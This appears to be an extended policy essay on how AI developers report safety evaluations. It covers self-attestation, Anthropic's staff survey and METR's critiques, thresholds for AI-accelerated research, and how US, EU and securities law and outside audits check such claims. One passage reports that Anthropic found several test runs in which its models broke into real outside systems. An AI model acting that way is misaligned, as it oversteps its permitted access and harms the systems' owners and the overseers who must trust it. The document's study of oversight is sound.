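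A change in what a company reports from one model to the next is more informative than a gap in a single report. Ho and Berg noticed that OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than the one for o1, though OpenAI still published o3's high scores. It would be more worrying if a company reported a test for one model and dropped it for the next without explanation. Graders using STREAM could miss this because they assess each report on its own.

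## Self-attestation in place of evaluation results

Sometimes a developer publishes no test result, only a statement that its model is safe enough. This is self-attestation if readers don't get the evidence they would need to check the statement. Readers can at least ask for a confidence interval when a model report lacks one, but here they have no result to ask about.

It isn't always obvious which statements count. Consider four sentences that the invented developer with the 100-question virology test might publish.

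The following statement is a self-report: "A helpful-only copy of the model, with access to the scientific literature, answered an average of 59 questions out of 100 correctly over five runs." It is not a self-attestation, because readers know the method, and an outside evaluator who had the questions and the model could repeat the test.

If a developer reports only that a model scored 59% on its own virology test, readers can't tell whether 59% is high or low, or how hard the staff tried to get the model to do well. The score still has some value, because a later test could contradict it. But if the developer adds that the model is therefore below its threshold, that claim is self-attestation.

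A developer may give reasons that readers can assess but not verify, such as "Our experts judged the risk low because the model got quantities wrong and didn't notice when its plans had failed." Readers can't check what the experts saw, but they can judge whether the reasons, if true, would support the conclusion. A virologist might object, for example, that a novice could look the quantities up. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel weapons rested mostly on this kind of argument from attested facts.

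"Our experts judged the risk low." Here readers can evaluate only the company's reputation.

The answer also depends on who is reading. If the developer shows its evidence to an outside evaluator, the evaluator can check the last sentence, but everyone else still has only the developer's assurance.

### Why judgement replaces measurement

If a model solves 50 out of 50 tasks, its testers learn that it can do tasks of about that difficulty, but not whether it can do harder ones. A developer that still believes the model is limited needs a harder test or another kind of evidence, as OpenAI did after o3 reached expert level on most of its biology tests.

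Harder tests are expensive. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model fails half the time. To measure longer horizons, someone has to write longer tasks and usually pay people to attempt them. If three experts each spend four weeks on each of 20 tasks, the total is about five years of work, and new models may reach the limit of what the tasks can measure before the experts finish. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Claude Mythos was already above the range where METR's method is reliable. At a stricter standard of 80% success, there were still enough tasks on which models were unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

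Even when models have not yet reached the top score on two tests, the results can conflict. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares two of the model's results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone has to judge which result is the better guide, because no benchmark measures that.

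Judgement is also convenient. Asking staff what they think is much quicker than building a test.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February assessed the danger from AI models that can do research by themselves. The company worried that such models could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations. If the models also had dangerous goals, they could cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for weaker ones.

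The executive summary describes the model as "far from being able to fully automate" the necessary research. In the detailed section, Anthropic wrote only that it was "not at (or very close to)" that point, a noticeably weaker claim that someone who read just the summary would have missed.

The evidence for either version was thin. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

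Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five never directly answered the question.

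METR discovered this because Anthropic had shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. In its original May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR found no "critical" issues, which it defined as those likely to overturn the conclusion. It called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without overturning the conclusion.

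| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" (original review only) | Significant |
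| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |

METR worried more about the answer options than about the sample size. Suppose Anthropic had surveyed a thousand employees, and each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher. All of them would have chosen "<50%", and the company could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

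The objection about calibration (how well people's stated confidence matches what happens) comes from METR's own experiments. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging them. People may also be answering different questions, some about speed and others about value. METR (2026) distinguished between the two in a survey of technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in a fraction of the usual time, but gain little if the chart isn't important to the project.

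The problems with the survey's wording were less serious. Anthropic called the document the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that a worrying result could trigger, and told staff that it was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even without pressure, following up with only some respondents can bias the result. If two of the other eleven employees had misread the question and answered too low, nobody would have contacted them to find out. Developers create the same bias when they rerun a test only after an unwelcome score.

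METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

So Anthropic appears to have been right, which is some evidence that its staff had good judgement. But much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from the months after the release. Someone who wanted to know in February whether the release was safe had little to rely on except the survey.

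### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety framework. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model meets the new threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power.

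This was an improvement in one respect, since METR had criticised the February report for ignoring acceleration short of full automation. It also included a number. But Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to understand. He expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

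In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident in this assessment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a more detailed private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

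The public wording, "less than 2", was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of just below 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Given the errors expected in such a calculation, there was also a substantial chance that the true figure was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative, and that wording seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

Anthropic's next public figure was also a bound. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If the two documents measure the same thing, 1.97 is consistent with both "not yet 2" and "at least 1.5", but even a careful reader would not have worked out that figure from the two bounds.

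On November 5, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to prompt precautions while the risk is still low.

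METR based its view partly on its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate investigation from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

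Part of the difficulty is the choice of baseline. METR's investigation compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. For example, if a measure of ability rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, but by 14 during the best stretch, then a rate of 20 points a year is twice the average but only about 1.4 times the best. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, still concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

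In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

The framework allows for this, since expected acceleration counts as much as observed acceleration. The wording also means Anthropic didn't have to say its August assessment had been wrong. But the new statement is self-attestation too, because readers can't see the forecasts behind it. People tend to believe a company that admits to something unwelcome, and in this case they are probably right to. For investors, though, the admission is partly welcome, because it means the company's products are improving faster than planned.

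### Threshold decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was below its threshold for "High" ability in self-improvement. It published the model's score, 78% on a set of bugs from OpenAI's own research, but not the threshold. In August, Anthropic had done the reverse, publishing its threshold but not how close its estimate came. Readers need both numbers to check such a decision, so in both cases they had to trust the company. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in self-improvement, but without the earlier threshold, readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra had only just missed it.

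OpenAI also supplied a more useful kind of assurance when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025. METR asked it to answer an "assurance checklist" about things that could make the test results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence in the results. METR still relied partly on OpenAI's word, but METR had chosen the questions, and a specific answer is riskier to fake than a general statement that the model is safe, because a leaked document or a former employee could contradict it.

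David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has criticised the conditions in which the company makes such judgements. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He thinks that fixing problems as they come up won't work once AI systems act autonomously, and wants laboratories to have layers of protection against human error, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do.

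OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing, and had also stopped training its most advanced models.

Robinson's complaint was about haste and culture, and nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI falsified results. But haste is a particular problem for self-attestation, because a rushed judgement that the risk is low reads the same as a careful one. If staff rush a benchmark, an outsider may later get a different score and notice.

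### The case for taking a company's word

The best argument for self-attestation is that the company knows more about its models than anyone else. Its staff use unreleased models every day, see how training is going, and can ask the people who built them. METR needed private data from Anthropic to judge the August report properly, and no outsider could have written a better report from public information.

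But a company that knows more than it publishes can give readers a less accurate picture than its own, as Anthropic did in August. It can also share what it knows with outsiders, as four companies did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic accepts part of this objection in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which acknowledges that the world can't see what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic now publishes measures of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

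Companies also have incomplete knowledge of their own models' behavior. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted the review. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only three. By September 9 the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

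A second argument is that judgement is unavoidable, because developers define most thresholds in words, test scores reach their maximum, and different measures give conflicting results. A company that waited for a decisive score before acting would either never release a model or never hold one back.

A company does have to make judgements, but that doesn't mean it has to keep its reasoning private. Anthropic could have published the survey questions, the first and revised answers, and the result that would have changed its mind, without helping anyone build a weapon. It could also have made its judgements easier to check later by asking staff for percentages. The survey question was about what would be possible within three months, so Anthropic could have compared those percentages with what happened. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know whether events that staff called 10%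 likely happened about one time in ten.

The remaining argument is that false statements can damage the developer that makes them. A developer that wrongly attests to safety may lose customers, employees and the trust of governments, besides facing any legal liability. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell to businesses that care about reliability, so this risk is a real deterrent.

How well this deterrent works depends on how likely the company is to get caught. If a misleading sentence is worth $10 million to a company and outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing it, the company would have to expect exposure to lose it more than $200 million for honesty to be more profitable. The deterrent is even weaker against statements that are incomplete but not false. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was never shown to be false, and the public learned of the private wording only because Anthropic had let METR read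 it.

Even when a company publishes something damaging, few people may notice. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious part of the report, but most coverage led with a change in Anthropic's rating of a different risk.

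Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company, since the one that discloses more is easier to criticise. METR could fault the staff survey in detail because Anthropic had reported the survey, disclosed the five dissenting answers in its system card, and shared the questions. Some readers give a company credit for disclosure, but not all do. Mowshowitz disputed many of the arguments in the August report, yet came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic because it had revealed so much that it could have withheld.

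## What the law requires developers to publish

Developers can now face fines for publishing misleading safety statements. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York and Illinois have passed similar ones, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. None of these laws requires developers to publish more than a summary of their test results.

| Law | Who has to publish | What the public gets about test results | Who checks | Maximum fine |
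|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Summaries | Nobody routinely, though a new state office can add reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
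| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | The same | Machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (from August 2025) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations | A summary, in some cases | The European Commission's AI Office, which receives a fuller report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

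### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires large developers to publish two main documents. One is a safety framework, which the developer must follow. The other is a transparency report for each new model, due no later than the model's release. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary model card with this information is enough.

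The law doesn't define "summary" or name any test. It requires none of the details in the STREAM standard, such as the number of human experts or the model version tested. Developers also choose their own capability thresholds. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. These rules don't cover a company that publishes only its best programming scores.

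Suppose SB 53 covers the invented developer with the 100-question virology test. The developer could report that it had tested the model's knowledge of virology and found it below the threshold. It could probably leave out the less flattering score of 74 and the uplift study it had considered and dropped. But if its framework had promised an uplift study for every major model, dropping the study would break the law, because a large developer must comply with its own framework.

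This rule makes a precise framework much more valuable to readers but also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can change a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. These requirements help when a company blacks out a paragraph, but a company writing a summary can leave the information out from the start and have no redaction to explain.

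A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The transparency-report rule therefore doesn't require a company to publish anything about an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

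### When a safety statement breaks the law

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

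The word "misleading" matters because developers can usually report selectively without saying anything false. A prosecutor would have a fairly clear case against a developer that knew one biology test had crossed its threshold and told the public only about three that hadn't. The invented developer would be much harder to prosecute. Averaging five runs is a normal way to report them, and the developer could argue that choosing the average of 59 over the 74 was reasonable.

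Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research would be even harder to prosecute. The company privately estimated a speedup of just under 2x, so the statement matched what it believed. A prosecutor would also have to show that a claim about the speed of research was a claim about catastrophic risk.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk but faces no fine under SB 53.

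The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most $50,000. Late changes to the bill, listed in a California State Assembly analysis, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

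### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". According to the Carnegie report of November 2026, the state trusts AI companies to design their own precautions because they have much of the relevant expertise, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim.

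So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The law's text largely supports this objection. It gives no official a routine right to test a model or to compare a published summary with the full results. The Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted documents in a lawsuit, and they should still exist because of the five-year rule, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem.

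Employees are the people most likely to know that a company left out a result. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections may be the law's best defence against selective reporting, but they would be better if they also covered contractors, whom legislators removed from them late in the process.

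Singer and colleagues are more positive about the law than its critics, but they agree that it is unfinished. They write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

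The shortage of evaluators is the most serious of these gaps for anyone relying on published results. If the Attorney General suspected that a biology score was misleading, the state would need people who could judge the test and perhaps repeat it. According to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

### New York and Illinois

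New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The rules on redactions and misleading statements are also the same. New York's wording differs slightly in requiring the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", which might give officials grounds to reject a vague framework.

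The more important difference is that New York's final text (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law and lets that office consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for example, propose that developers publish confidence intervals or state which result would have crossed a threshold. California would probably need a new law to require either.

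Large developers also have to file a "disclosure statement" with the office every two years. The items the law lists for the statement cover ownership, addresses and contacts, not tests. A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day.

New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. This matters less for companies whose safety staff work in California, because California's protections cover those employees.

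Illinois goes further than both. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

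The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law on frameworks and reports, including the duty to summarise test results and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare the hypothetical developer's published sentence with its test records, find the 74, and ask why the company left it out. Of the American laws described here, this one comes closest to catching cherry-picking before anyone complains.

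An auditor could also do only a light check of paperwork, because the standard is whether the developer has "substantially complied" and the law doesn't require anyone to rerun a test. If a company commits to only one easy test in its framework, it can run that test, report it accurately and get a clean audit. The audits are also annual, while developers now release new models every few months, so an auditor may discover a misleading claim after customers have moved on to the next model.

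Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. So the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence, and the public and the state have to trust that the auditor examined it thoroughly enough.

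Illinois also requires the summaries of test results to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to notice when a company reports a test for one model but not the next. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules only if it has matching requirements for risk assessments and independent audits. Congress could still override the state law.

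### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results for the regulator. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't require them to publish their test results.

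Most of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. The report has to explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Critics of American model reports have been asking for something similar. The report also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are a simple protection against cherry-picking, although five are too few to reveal a rare problem.

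The public gets much less. A company has to publish a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

The AI Office can demand further documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies, including for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. "Incomplete" covers a company that hands over only its good results. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

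European officials are therefore much better able to check a claim than Californian officials are. Readers outside the AI Office may not benefit directly, because they can't see the full report and might not learn whether anyone checked it.

### Consumer protection and securities law

Older laws against deception also apply to AI companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

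The agency is using its long-standing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. With a subpoena, it can obtain internal records that a model report omits, which is a more thorough check than anything SB 53 routinely requires. A subpoena doesn't show that a company deceived anyone, however. These checks are also unpredictable because the agency decides which companies to investigate, and much of what it finds may stay private.

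Securities law applies to companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also prohibits half-truths, statements that mislead by what they leave out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that pure silence doesn't violate this part of the rule.

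A company that says nothing about its biology tests is usually safe from such a claim, but one that announces three good results and hides a fourth, bad one is taking a risk, at least if the fourth would matter to investors. The rule discourages cherry-picking, but it can also lead cautious lawyers to recommend publishing nothing.

Statements of opinion get limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We judge the risk to be low" could mislead in the same way if the company had never run the tests investors would assume it had relied on.

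The *Omnicare* case was about registration statements, the documents that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors who sue over a false registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic said in a registration statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so it had a stronger legal reason to be careful there than in a blog post.

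Investors' claims can also be far larger than a state fine. If a company sells 100 million shares and the price falls $5 below the offer price because a false statement comes to light, investors could claim up to $500 million.

Securities law protects only investors, and only against losing money. A company might overstate how well its safeguards work without affecting its share price. People hurt by a dangerous model can't sue under securities law unless they also bought the company's shares.

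### The White House Accord

The newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

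The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a list. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has agreed to do:

- By December 31, 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

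The roadmap is the only item on the list that the companies have agreed to announce. They haven't set a date for the auditors to finish, and the list doesn't include publishing the findings. It is also unclear from the list whether the auditors will compare published model reports with the underlying test records. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive a highly critical report in April and keep it private without missing a deadline.

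The accord could still help before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. An auditor who finds a misleading claim can at least tell the board, and a company that has already hired an auditor will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

### Which rules lead to a check

Suppose a company publishes the sentence "Our model does not reach our biological threshold." California and New York can fine the company if the sentence is misleading, but no official has to look at the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission and shareholders can force a company to hand over its records, usually after something has gone wrong. These rules make lying riskier, so a reader can reasonably trust the sentence a little more, although it is still self-attestation.

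Of these jurisdictions, only the EU and Illinois have rules that allow a developer's claims to be checked. The EU's AI Office receives supporting evidence without needing grounds for suspicion and can test the model itself, so it can check the results as well as the paperwork. From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to examine whether the company followed its framework and the law, and at least part of the auditor's conclusion will be public. The accord may produce similar audits sooner, but unless the companies publish the findings, readers will know only that an auditor was hired.

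## What outside evaluators can verify

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have a developer's test records to go through and will need to know what to look for. Take the sentence the invented developer published about its 100-question virology test: "The model performs below expert level on virology troubleshooting and does not reach our biological threshold." To rely on it, an outsider would have to establish six facts:

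1. The model that took the test is the one the report names.
2. Staff used the test and the settings that the report describes.
3. The report covers all the relevant runs.
4. The elicitation was strong enough to bring out what the model can do.
5. The scoring was right.
6. The conclusion follows from the results.

Anyone can buy access to the released model, but it helps with fewer of these than one might expect.

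| Fact | What the released model is good for | What else an outsider may need |
|---|---|---|
| Right model | Testing the product, but not earlier or helpful-only copies | Records that link each score to a snapshot |
| Test and settings as stated | Repeating a public benchmark | The private questions, the prompts and the logs |
| All relevant runs reported | Almost nothing | A full list of runs, and staff who know what else the company tried |
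| Strong enough elicitation | Showing that more effort raises the score, if the safeguards allow it | The unreleased helpful-only model, and time to work with it |
| Correct scoring | Grading new answers | The original answers and the marking scheme |
| Conclusion follows | Very little | The threshold, the company's reasoning, and often the people who made the decision |

An outsider can check several of these facts at once by rerunning a public benchmark. If the released model gets about the same score, the developer probably described the model, the settings and the scoring correctly. But the invented developer tested a helpful-only copy on private questions, and its customers have access to neither. A customer who wrote 100 similar questions would find that the product refuses about 20 of them.

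Even a perfect rerun wouldn't show whether the developer had reported everything. It would confirm the average of 59 without revealing that the same five runs could also give a score of 74, or that staff had considered an uplift study and dropped it. The company's logs should contain the runs, but the dropped study may be mentioned only in an email or not written down at all, so an evaluator has to ask staff which tests they planned and didn't carry out.

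Scoring is much easier to check if the evaluator has the records, and checking it doesn't require access to the model. Five runs of 100 questions produce 500 answers. If a virologist regrades a random 60 of them and finds no mistakes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the grades are wrong, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%.

Elicitation is the hardest of the six to verify. Records show what the staff tried, but not what a better prompt would have achieved. An outsider can prove that the elicitation was too weak by getting a higher score, but nobody can prove that it was strong enough. The best available evidence of that would be skilled people trying hard for a long time without getting a higher score, so it matters that Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

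The last fact is mostly a matter of argument, and an outsider can sometimes assess it from documents alone. For example, METR based its objections to Anthropic's staff survey on the questions and the company's summaries of the answers.

### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know which of these facts the auditor checked and which the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, for this purpose. The paper uses "auditing" to mean that a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges the developer's practices against relevant standards.

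AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of one system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, ending in continuous verification that could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

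These levels correspond roughly to the six facts, although they don't refer to them. An AAL-1 auditor of the invented developer could regrade the answers, repeat the test on a model the company supplied, and judge whether the score of 59 supports the conclusion. The auditor would mostly have to believe the company about which snapshot it had supplied and whether there were other runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the published score with internal records and interview the people who ran the test. This would probably reveal the score of 74 and the abandoned uplift study, unless someone had decided to hide them. Only an AAL-4 audit would deal with a company that keeps a second set of records.

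METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. This limit is serious but perhaps not the most urgent, because most of the misleading results described so far came from genuine scores and choices about what to publish with them, not from forged records. An AAL-2 audit would catch many of these results.

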